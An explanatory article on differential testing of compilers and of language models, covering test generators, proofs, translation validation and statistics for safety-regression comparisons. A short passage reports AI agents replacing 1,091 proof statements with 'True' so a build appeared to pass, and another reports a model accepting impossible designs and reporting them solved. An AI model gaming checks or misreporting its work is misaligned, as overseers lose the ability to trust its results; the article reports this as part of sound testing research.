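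The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of most test suites. But a report on the project's GitHub page showed that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then repeatedly tested the compiler with YARPGen. He shortened each failing program and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could use GCC and LLVM as references and had no other guidance. After 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000 YARPGen programs and a similar number of Csmith programs found no more miscompilations.

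Most of the bugs were basic misunderstandings of C. For instance, `-8u` is unsigned, so with 32 bits its value is 2³² − 8, or 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as −8. In another bug, the compiler ignored conversions to smaller types when it worked out conditions in advance, so it could choose the wrong branch. For example, converting 256 to an 8-bit number gives 0, which counts as false, but the compiler could treat it as true.

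Regehr doubts that his group ever found a bug like these in GCC, where random testing mostly exposes faults in the optimizer. Comparing optimization levels would probably have missed several of these bugs, because they were in the basic translation of C, which every level uses. Jones writes in *An LLM generated C compiler* that at least one of the compiler's optimizations does nothing, so switching it on and off would compare the compiler with itself.

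GCC was not a fully independent reference. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, wrote on the website of his company Modular that GCC and LLVM were clearly in Claude's training data and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. If Claude copied a mistake from GCC, a comparison with GCC would not reveal it. Claude's compiler also used GCC to compile the code for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, so a comparison on that code would have been between GCC and itself.

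Jones found that the compiler handled correct C well but was very poor at detecting errors in incorrect C. Csmith and YARPGen do not test error detection because they aim to generate only valid programs. There was also a false alarm when one program acquired undefined behavior while Regehr was shortening it. Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler, but Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

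### Comparing the code itself

A compiler can also produce a program that gives the right answer but is needlessly slow or large. Comparing the program's results cannot reveal this, but comparing the generated machine code can. Barany (2018), in *Finding Missed Compiler Optimizations by Differential Testing*, did this for GCC, Clang and a third C compiler, CompCert. One of his examples is this function:

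```c
int fn1(int p, int q) {
    return q + (p % 6) / 9;
}
```

The remainder `p % 6` is always between −5 and 5, so the integer division `(p % 6) / 9` always gives 0. GCC's version returned `q` directly, while Clang's calculated the remainder and the quotient first. Both versions are correct, but Clang's developers learned from the difference that they had missed an optimization, and they added it.

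Barany's tool gives each compiled function a score:

s = Σ_b w_b · Σ_{i in b} c(i)

Here b is a block of instructions, w_b is an estimate of how often the block runs, and c(i) is the number of points for instruction i. When the tool counts memory reads, for example, c(i) is 1 for an instruction that reads one value from memory and 0 for one that reads none. The tool assumes that every loop runs eight times, so an instruction inside two nested loops counts 64 times. If two compilers' scores differ enough, C-Reduce shortens the source code while preserving the difference. The compiled code never has to run, so the tester needs no inputs. A person still has to check each result, because a difference in score may be trivial.

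In *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs*, Italiano and Cummins (2025) looked for compiled code that was larger than necessary. They started with a one-line function and had a language model, Llama 3.1, complicate it step by step, with instructions such as "add pointers code". After each step, they applied one of four comparisons.

| What they compared | What they treated as suspicious |
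|---|---|
| A program before and after adding code that never runs | Any change in the generated code |
| One compiler's smallest-size setting and another setting, such as `-O3` | The other setting produces code at least about 5% smaller |
| A released version of a compiler and the newest development version | The newest version produces larger code |
| Two different compilers | A difference in size of about 10% or more |

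In one case, five changes and a minute of computing produced a function that GCC 15 compiled into 36% more code than GCC 14 did. Altogether, the method found 24 confirmed bugs in compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift.

A language model may not be the best source of C test programs. In *On the Practicality of LLM-Based Compiler Fuzzing* (2025), Ricardo, Santos Junior and colleagues report that Csmith generated 2,063 programs in three hours, while Llama 3.1 generated 186. Just under 5% of the compilable programs from each revealed a code-size problem, so Csmith found nearly 20 times as many problems. The team used a much smaller version of Llama than Italiano and Cummins had, which makes the comparison less conclusive. Language models also have the advantage of switching easily to other languages, whereas Csmith generates only C.

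Many of the inefficiencies that such comparisons reveal have little effect on speed. Modern processors work on several instructions at once, so a loop with six instructions may run as fast as one with five. In *The Unseen Delta*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) used simulation and their own judgment to assess 34 missed optimizations from earlier research. They rated only 11 as having a high impact: 6 of the 7 from real software and 5 of the 27 from artificial programs.

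Liu and colleagues therefore started with running time. They compiled real-world benchmark programs with GCC 15.1 and Clang 20.1 and found performance differences of 5% to 80.8%. To find the code responsible, they used the processor's built-in counters, which record events such as delays in fetching data from memory. They checked each cause by replacing the slow code in one compiler's executable with the faster code from the other's.

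*CLower*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, looks for unnecessary memory accesses that a compiler has added. These accesses leave the program's results correct and may take little time, but they can give an attacker more opportunities to interfere.

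## Which compiler bugs escape every comparison?

A bug can escape a comparison for four reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| Why the bug escapes | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| No test triggers it | Csmith never writes functions that take a variable number of arguments | More varied tests |
| The error never reaches the compared output | A program overwrites a wrong value before printing its checksum | Comparing intermediate results too |
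| All variants make the same error | The Ubuntu build of GCC got the five-line function wrong at every optimization level | Less similar variants |
| The specification is wrong or unclear | C99 did not list `INT_MIN % -1` as undefined, but most compilers treated it that way | Correcting the specification |

The remainder `INT_MIN % -1` is mathematically 0, but the corresponding division overflows. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith's arithmetic wrappers to avoid the expression because the C standard at the time did not clearly define its behavior. The 2011 edition made it explicitly undefined.

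### Separately written programs that fail together

Common-mode failure was a concern in safety engineering long before Csmith. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some advocates also wanted to test such programs by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any answer on which they agreed, which is differential testing.

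These uses depend on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment only after it passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of an extensively tested 28th program.

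The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If p_i is the probability that program i fails on a test, and the programs fail independently, then the probability that more than one fails is

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ = ∏(1 − p_i) and P₁ = P₀ · Σ p_i / (1 − p_i).

If programs fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, this formula predicts about 126 such tests in a million, but they observed 1,255.

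| Programs failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess is far too large to be chance. Shared teaching does not explain the common faults the researchers analyzed, since each involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson also rejected the specification as the cause, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They attributed the faults they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because of rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle at the middle point would be 180 degrees, not zero.

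A comparison could still catch errors in the 1,255 cases, because programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong results. And since at most eight programs failed at once, comparing all 27 would have exposed a problem every time. Comparing only two programs is riskier. Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20 also failed on all of them. If their wrong results were identical, comparing these two would never have revealed program 8's fault.

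Yang and colleagues contrasted this experiment with their own finding that no two unrelated compilers had given the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Their explanation, that optimizers work on very different internal representations, fits the faults that Knight and Leveson found. The students made mistakes in geometry that the specification required all of them to handle. Optimizer bugs usually arise in tasks that the C standard doesn't cover, such as tracking which values a register holds, and each compiler team approaches these tasks in its own way.

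The finding does have a blind spot, since an error shared by every compiler would have left the researchers no mismatch to examine.

According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made software so much cheaper to produce that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification, although those written by similar models may share errors.

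### A fault that GCC and LLVM share

GCC and LLVM have since been caught making the same mistake. Lee, Hur and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling High-Level Optimizations and Low-Level Code in LLVM*, give a program that both miscompile. With some variables renamed, its main part is:

```c
int a = 0, y[1], x = 0;
uintptr_t dest = (uintptr_t)&x;         /* address of x */
uintptr_t yend = (uintptr_t)(y + 1);    /* address just past y */
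int apart = (dest != yend);

if (apart) { a = 100; dest = yend; }
if (apart) { a = 100; dest = (uintptr_t)y; }

*(int *)dest = 15;
printf("a=%d x=%d\n", a, x);
```

The correct output depends on where the compiler places the variables in memory.

| Position of `x` | Value of `apart` | Where the program stores 15 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after `y` | 0 | In `x` | `a=0 x=15` |
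| Anywhere else | 1 | In `y` | `a=100 x=0` |

GCC 7 and Clang 5.0, both at `-O2`, produced executables that printed `a=0 x=0`, which is impossible under either arrangement.

The error concerns pointer provenance, meaning the object from which a program derived a pointer. C does not allow a program to reach one object through a pointer derived from another, even if the address is right. This rule lets a compiler assume that a write through a pointer to `y` leaves `x` unchanged. The compiler goes wrong when it replaces `dest` with `yend`, because it loses the fact that `dest` came from `x`. The replacement seems harmless because the two are equal after the first `if`, whether or not the branch ran. But every address that the final write could use now comes from `y`, so the compiler treats `x` as unchanged and prints its original value.

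In the GCC bug report *Too strong optimizations int -> pointer casts*, Pinski (2015) replies to Alexander Cherepanov, who thought that when an equality check ignores provenance, GCC may replace one variable with another that has the wrong provenance. Lee and colleagues similarly trace LLVM's error to its assumption that a pointer converted to an integer and back is the same as the original pointer.

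This is consistent with what Yang and colleagues observed, because Csmith is designed to generate programs with only one correct output, and this program has two. But it weakens their explanation. The two compilers have different internal representations, yet their optimizers made equivalent mistakes because both teams wanted the same useful optimizations and neither had precise rules for pointers. Lee and colleagues note that both compilers' memory models, the rules for how programs may use memory, were informal.

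The lack of rules also made it hard to say what counted as a bug. In a 2017 discussion of a related report on LLVM's bug tracker, the developer Daniel Berlin called the claim that the result was not allowed "not clearly right". He wrote that the problem would not be fixed until LLVM had a better memory model. Lee and colleagues designed one, and their prototype compiled the program correctly. But a 2025 report, *Pointer equality propagated without regard to provenance*, shows that the problem persisted.

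### Planting faults to measure sensitivity

When a comparison finds no mismatches, either there are no faults or the comparison can't detect them. A tester can find out more by planting known faults and counting how many tests reveal each one.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes moving CompCert, a C compiler, from one proof assistant to another. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. CompCert's developers had used one called Rocq to prove that the compiler's main stages preserve a program's meaning. In about six weeks, one expert directing a group of AI agents rewrote those stages and their proofs for another proof assistant, Lean. The new proofs show that the new compiler is correct under its own definition of C, but not that it behaves like the original, so the team compared the two.

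The tests used 22,062 records from Csmith, YARPGen, EMI variants, existing test suites, handwritten programs and old CompCert bugs. For each record, the team compiled the program with both compilers at `-O0` and `-O2`, then compared the exit status and printed output. They found 37 mismatches, none of which came from an error in the rewriting. Two involved undefined behavior. In the other 35, a program compiled by one of the two compilers passed a struct to a function compiled by GCC, but the function read from a different memory location than the one holding the struct.

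On another 362 records, the old and new compilers agreed with each other but not with an outside reference, such as GCC, Clang or the test's expected output. Some of these differences may be legitimate, but comparing only the two compilers would not reveal any that are errors.

The team also compared the two compilers' intermediate code at nine points during translation. This test is stricter than comparing output, because a badly copied optimization may merely miss opportunities, so that the program runs more slowly but still prints the right answer. The intermediate code was identical at every point for all 18,807 programs compared at `-O2`.

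To check that this test could fail, Wang and colleagues altered the new compiler's stages one at a time and ran 180 programs through each altered version. Three of the changes only weakened an optimization.

| Optimization | Deliberate change | Programs that revealed it, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant propagation, which works out values in advance | Stop simplifying conditions | 27 |
| Common subexpression elimination, which avoids repeating work | Forget all earlier memory reads after any write | 39 |
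| Dead code elimination, which removes useless work | Never remove a useless write to memory | 43 |

The comparison traced each fault to the correct stage. No proof had to change, because a compiler that optimizes less can still be correct. Comparing printed output would also have missed these faults, no matter how many programs the team ran.

Most programs failed to reveal a given fault, but thousands of programs together will usually reveal it unless it is rare. If a fault shows up in a fraction p of programs, the probability that n random programs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the fault that 27 of 180 programs revealed, p is 0.15, and 30 programs would all miss it less than 1% of the time. LLVM 2.8 miscompiled about two Csmith programs in a million, and 18,807 programs would all miss a fault that rare about 96% of the time. Planted faults are therefore useful for measuring sensitivity only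 to the extent that real faults resemble them.

CompCert's standard tool for printing intermediate code leaves out some details, so two versions that differ in those details can look identical. The team extended the tool to print everything, then planted another set of faults in the details it had left out. One fault changed the last bit of a floating-point constant. It affected 14 of 180 programs, and the comparison revealed it in all 14.

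No number of tests could reveal a fault in the parser or the assembler, because the old and new compilers share them.

### Do the missed bugs matter?

If random testing mostly finds bugs that ordinary programs never trigger, the bugs it misses may not matter much either. *Compiler fuzzing*, by Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, examines how much bugs found by random testing affect real software. An earlier version of the article, *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), describes 45 LLVM miscompilation bugs and their effects on 309 Debian Linux packages. Random testing tools had found 27 of the bugs, users had reported 10, and the other 8 came from Alive, a tool that tries to prove optimizations correct.

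For each bug, the researchers built every package and followed the fault in three stages.

1. They added warnings to the compiler to record whether it ran the faulty code and whether the conditions for the bug seemed to be met.
2. They compiled the package with the buggy compiler and with a version in which only that bug was fixed, then compared the two executables.
3. If the executables differed, they ran the package's own tests on both.

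| | Found by random testing | Found by Alive | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 27 | 8 | 10 |
| Successful package builds | 8,284 | 2,472 | 3,070 |
| Compiler ran the faulty code | 70% | 43% | 65% |
| Bug may have been triggered | 28% | 13% | 19% |
| Executables differed | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| Test failures | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only two of the 13,826 builds led to a test failure. A bug found by EMI broke a test of the command-line program zsh, and a user-reported bug broke a test of the database library LevelDB. The researchers also tried SQLite, a database with unusually thorough tests. A bug found by Csmith made one test fail, but the miscompiled code was in the test and not in SQLite itself.

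Part of the explanation is that the compiler often runs its own faulty code without meeting the conditions for an error. Even when the executables differed, the researchers found many of the differences harmless. Developers tend to fix a bug cautiously, switching off some valid optimizations along with the faulty one, which also changes the executable. Other differences could affect the program's behavior only under very specific circumstances, many of them unlikely or impossible in that program.

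This is good evidence that a single known miscompilation rarely damages established software, but weaker evidence that the damage is almost zero, because the packages' tests could easily miss an error. In the 39 packages where the researchers could measure coverage, the tests ran a median of only 47% of the program's statements. About 13% of the test runs could not be completed. Debian's packages are also finished software, so their developers may already have rewritten code that a compiler mistranslated.

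Bugs that Csmith and the EMI tools found by random testing changed the executable in 8% of builds, compared with 2% for user-reported bugs. These results do not support the complaint that randomly found bugs are less realistic than those found by users. A bug that one user runs into is not especially likely to affect other people's programs.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reached a similar result for programs written in Rust, which also uses LLVM. These programs run on a system that proves mathematically that an executable ran correctly, so people may rely on the result without running the program again. The proof does not cover the step from source code to executable. The researchers built 13 programs with buggy and corrected compilers, which gave 552 successful pairs of builds. The executables were identical in 447 pairs and differed only in layout in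 another nine. The remaining 96 pairs gave the same results on every input tried. However, the researchers also showed that someone who knows of a bug can deliberately trigger it with source code that looks correct.

### Proof instead of comparison

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, and it doesn't depend on a second compiler being right. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert to see how well this works in practice. An early version miscompiled this function for PowerPC processors:

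```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` has type `int` and is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0, as if −1 were a large unsigned number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to include C's rules for converting between integer types.

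Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction containing −44,432, although the 16-bit field holds nothing below −32,768. The proof was valid but depended on the false assumption that such an instruction exists. In this case the assembler rejected the code, so no faulty program resulted.

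After these fixes, Yang and colleagues tested the 2011 development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no miscompilation. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none, and it had none of the optimizer bugs that they found in all the others.

CompCert's proofs took a lot of work. According to Wang and colleagues, the first version took about three person-years, and the executables it produces are still slower than GCC's. On 29 small programs, GCC's executables ran in about 80% of the time CompCert's took. But such work is getting faster. In 24 hours of active work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added three optimizations to the Lean version of CompCert, along with proofs that they are correct. The improved compiler produced programs that ran in 11.7% less time than the original CompCert's.

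A correct proof doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. While rewriting CompCert, AI agents replaced 1,091 of the statements to be proved with `True`, which is trivial to prove. The project still appeared to build successfully, but reviewers found the replacements by comparing the new statements with the originals.

Most compilers have no such proof, and proving all of GCC or LLVM correct would be an enormous task. Translation validation is a smaller task. It compares one function at a time, before and after an optimization, and tries to prove that the change is valid for every input. Unlike differential testing, it does not need a second compiler or a set of test inputs.

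For LLVM, a valid change must satisfy refinement, which is essentially the rule given earlier for C that a change must preserve the result of every run without undefined behavior. LLVM adds an intermediate case called poison, an ill-defined value that causes undefined behavior only if the program later uses it in certain ways. When the old function returns poison, the new one may return any value but must not have undefined behavior.

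Alive2, a widely used tool, turns this condition into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for an input that violates it. The solver can run out of time on complicated arithmetic. Alive2 also has to check each integer size separately, and it examines only a limited number of loop iterations.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, a tool that uses a language model to get around these limits. Trivet looks for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. For the proof, an ordinary program splits the problem into cases according to which operations could have undefined behavior. The program settles the routine cases and leaves the remaining steps to the model, such as showing that two formulas always give the same value. For the counterexample, the model suggests specific inputs on which the change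 might be invalid. Lean checks everything the model produces, so a mistake by the model can waste time but cannot make Trivet accept a false proof.

Of 148 LLVM transformations, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones correct and found counterexamples for 73 of the 74 invalid ones. For example, it proved in less than six minutes that, for 32-bit unsigned integers, dividing `x` by `y` and multiplying the result by `y` never gives more than `x`. Alive2 had not finished after two hours.

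Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid transformations that it could handle in principle. Liao and colleagues chose half of the 30 because Alive2 could not settle them in ten seconds, so this result does not represent its usual performance. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average. It would make sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for what remains.

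Trivet handles only integer operations and a few simple kinds of loop. It cannot yet check changes that involve memory, so it could not have caught the pointer error that GCC and LLVM share. Extending it to memory would require a formal statement of which pointer uses are allowed, and any mistake in that statement would carry over into the proofs.

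## How can two language models be compared when many answers are acceptable?

Comparing compilers relies on a specification, test programs with a single correct output, and executables that give the same output on every run. Testers of language models have none of these. No standard determines the right answer to a prompt, the text a user sends. A model asked how to build a bomb can acceptably refuse in one sentence, explain the law, or offer to discuss the history of mining. The set of permitted outputs for a prompt x, written R(x), is so large that two safe models will rarely produce the same one, so a tester who investigated every mismatch would investigate nearly every prompt.

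### Why a model disagrees with itself

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The software then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, which controls how much the choice varies. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer should be the same every time.

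In practice, a language model's output often varies even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

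The cause is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of additions depends on the batch size. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change a model's token scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one ranks first, and all later tokens depend on that choice.

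The researchers rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for one workload from 26 seconds to 42. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, is not a substitute. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, not the arithmetic.

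In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities themselves in four models on several kinds of processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. This suggests that a model's behavior will vary most on prompts where refusing and complying are both fairly likely.

Whether a model refuses a prompt can vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Two runs would differ on fewer prompts, since these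 figures count any change among five. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prompts whose labels varied were mostly requests for copyrighted text, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was among them.

Labels vary much less than text from run to run. At temperature 0, the text of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers differed across five runs for 82.4% of prompts, but the label changed for only 9.2%. Some of those changes came from the labeling model, which gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts where all five answers were identical.

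Larsen tested only small models, and larger ones may be more or less stable. A larger model's verdict can still depend on what the prompt asks for. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 5 descriptions of steel beams and spinning disks, half of them with a physically impossible load or speed. Opus 5 rejected every impossible design when the prompt asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, but when the prompt asked for a full set of calculations, it accepted some of those designs and reported the problem as solved. A fair comparison therefore requires giving both models each question in the same form.

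A model's noise floor is how much its answers differ when a tester repeats the same test. A difference between two models means little until the tester knows the noise floor.

### Comparing text and probabilities

Exact text is the simplest thing to compare but the least useful, because two long answers sampled at ordinary temperatures almost never match, even when they come from the same model. Comparing text is much more informative if both sides use the same random seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared seed to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Common sampling software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A tester who knows the seed can add the same random numbers to the scores from a trusted copy of the model. The tester runs the company's answer through that copy and measures, at each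 position, how far the company's token scores below the copy's own pick. Because the copy always works from the company's text, an early difference does not invalidate the later comparisons.

Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold for an alarm by measuring how much acceptable setups differ from one another. When both sides ran the model properly, more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, they could distinguish a model stored with 4 bits per number from the original almost perfectly.

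A tester can also compare next-token probabilities, which some companies supply along with the answer. These fluctuate too, but their averages are informative. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. To compare two models, the team requested one token of output ten times from each, averaged the logarithm of each token's probability, and measured the difference between the averages. They then shuffled the results between the two groups many times and recalculated the difference, to learn how large it could be by chance alone. This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at an estimated cost of 14 cents a year for hourly checks.

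When only text is available, the tester can collect several answers to each prompt from both models and ask whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers have the same token and use that count as a measure of similarity. They then calculate

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B).

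If the models behave identically, D should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected a quantized or watermarked model 77% of the time, with false alarms limited to 5%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. In 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta released.

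None of these methods shows whether a difference matters. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, which have nothing to do with code. They also found that D correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy on a set of programming problems. A variant can be as safe as its reference despite a large difference, or give dangerous answers to a few untested prompts despite a small one.

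| What the tester compares | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Any change in wording | Nearly every pair of long answers differs |
| Text with a shared random seed | Small changes to the model or its software | Needs the seed and a trusted copy |
| Next-token probabilities | Very small changes, at low cost | Many services do not supply them |
| Sets of answers | Changes in the overall pattern of answers | Needs repeated answers to each prompt |
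| Safe or unsafe verdicts | Changes in behavior that matter for safety | Depends on whoever or whatever gives the verdict |

### Comparing verdicts

To look for a safety regression, the tester has to reduce each answer to the property of interest, such as whether the model complied with a harmful request. Gao and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail measure can miss real differences between models. In a safety test this is mostly an advantage, because the measure ignores harmless changes of wording. But judging each answer requires an oracle, which differential testing was meant to avoid. People are too slow to read every answer in a large test, so testers usually rely on a classifier, often another language model.

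A classifier's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it flags as unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. If θ is the true rate of unsafe answers, the rate that the classifier reports is

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It will report about 3.8%, and more than half of the answers it flags will be safe. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from answers that people have labeled, then solving the equation for θ:

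θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the classifier's error rates are the same for both models, the reported difference between them has the right sign and is only somewhat too small, at 88% of the true difference in the example. But the error rates may differ even when the same classifier judges both models. If the specificity were 98% for the reference and 96.5% for the variant, two equally safe models would appear to differ by about 1.5 percentage points.

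Such a gap could easily arise from a change in style. *SARSteer*, a 2025 paper on models that take spoken input, reports that when people checked 500 of a judge's labels, they found it had flagged 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed only three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. This judge would rate a variant as less safe even if its refusals had merely become chattier. A change in style can also hide harm. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of the answers in one dataset, and the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points.

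The errors can even reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges assess models' answers to exam questions that had an answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but the judges' raw labels put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying the formula above with one pair of error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A different correction, based on separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. These judges were very poor at assessing Gemma's biology answers. A good safety classifier should do better, but the tester has to label some answers from each model by hand to find out whether it does.

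False positives inflate the failure rate more when a tester samples many answers to a prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them, because every answer is another chance for an error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared attacks on a model's safeguards and found that the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false positives.

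### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester sends each of 1,000 harmful prompts once to a reference model and once to a variant, and a classifier records whether each model complied. The example assumes the classifier makes no mistakes, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Variant complied | Variant refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference complied | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reference refused | 25 | 955 | 980 |
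| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The reference complied with 2.0% of the prompts and the variant with 3.5%, a net rise of 1.5 points. The totals don't show that 35 verdicts changed, 25 for the worse and 10 for the better. If 25 had changed in each direction, the totals would have been equal, and a tester who looked only at them would have missed all 50 changes.

Could the rise be due to chance? The prompts on which the models agree don't help to answer this. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, describes a standard method, McNemar's test, that uses only the pairs that differ. If neither model is more likely to comply, each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way. With b = 25 changes for the worse and c = 10 for the better, the test statistic is

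(b − c)² / (b + c) = 15² / 35 = 225 / 35 ≈ 6.43.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. An exact version of the test gives 1.7%, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the simple version performs better.

The next question is how large the rise might be. With n = 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is

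√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(35 − 0.225) / 1,000 ≈ 0.59 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.59, or about 0.3 to 2.7 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would have given a wider interval, about 0.1 to 2.9 points, so it helps to use the same prompts for both models.

A developer usually wants to show that a variant is not meaningfully worse than the original. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show this, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Medical researchers often mistake such a result for proof that treatments are equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies, 59 of which claimed equivalence on this basis. No test can prove that two rates are exactly equal, because that would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* explains. Medical researchers can instead choose a non-inferiority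 margin, which is the largest worsening they will accept, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the worsening lies below it.

The variant passes with a margin of 3 points, because the interval ends at 2.7, but fails with a margin of 1 point. Failing means only that the test has not ruled out a true rise of more than 1 point. The rise could still be smaller, since the interval starts at 0.3. A variant can also pass while being worse than the reference. This one meets the 3-point margin despite fairly strong evidence that it complies more often. A 3-point margin is also generous for a reference that complies only 2% of the time, because a variant could more than double that rate and still pass. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says that researchers should choose and justify the margin before the test, which prevents them from picking one to fit the result.

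Now suppose the tester sends the same prompts to the reference a second time, and 24 verdicts differ from its first run. This is the noise floor. Counts of this size easily vary by five or six, so 35 is not clearly higher than 24. Most of the 35 changes could be ordinary run-to-run variation on borderline prompts, so it would be wrong to report that the variant has lost its safeguards on the 25 prompts that got worse.

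But the noise floor does not explain the net rise. Random variation should change about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other, so the reference's 24 changes should split roughly 12 and 12, whereas the variant's 35 changes split 25 and 10. McNemar's test already allows for this noise because it uses only the direction of the changes. If the reference's 24 changes had split 20 and 4, something other than chance would have changed between the two runs, such as the server's software or the classifier, and the tester would have to find the cause before trusting either comparison.

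Subtracting 24 from 35 to get 11 "real" regressions would also be a mistake. The variant may have become slightly more likely to comply with hundreds of prompts without clearly switching from refusal to compliance on any of them. To find out which prompts the variant handles worse, the tester has to send them to both models many more times and count only the new answers. The original answers are biased because the tester picked those prompts for their bad results.

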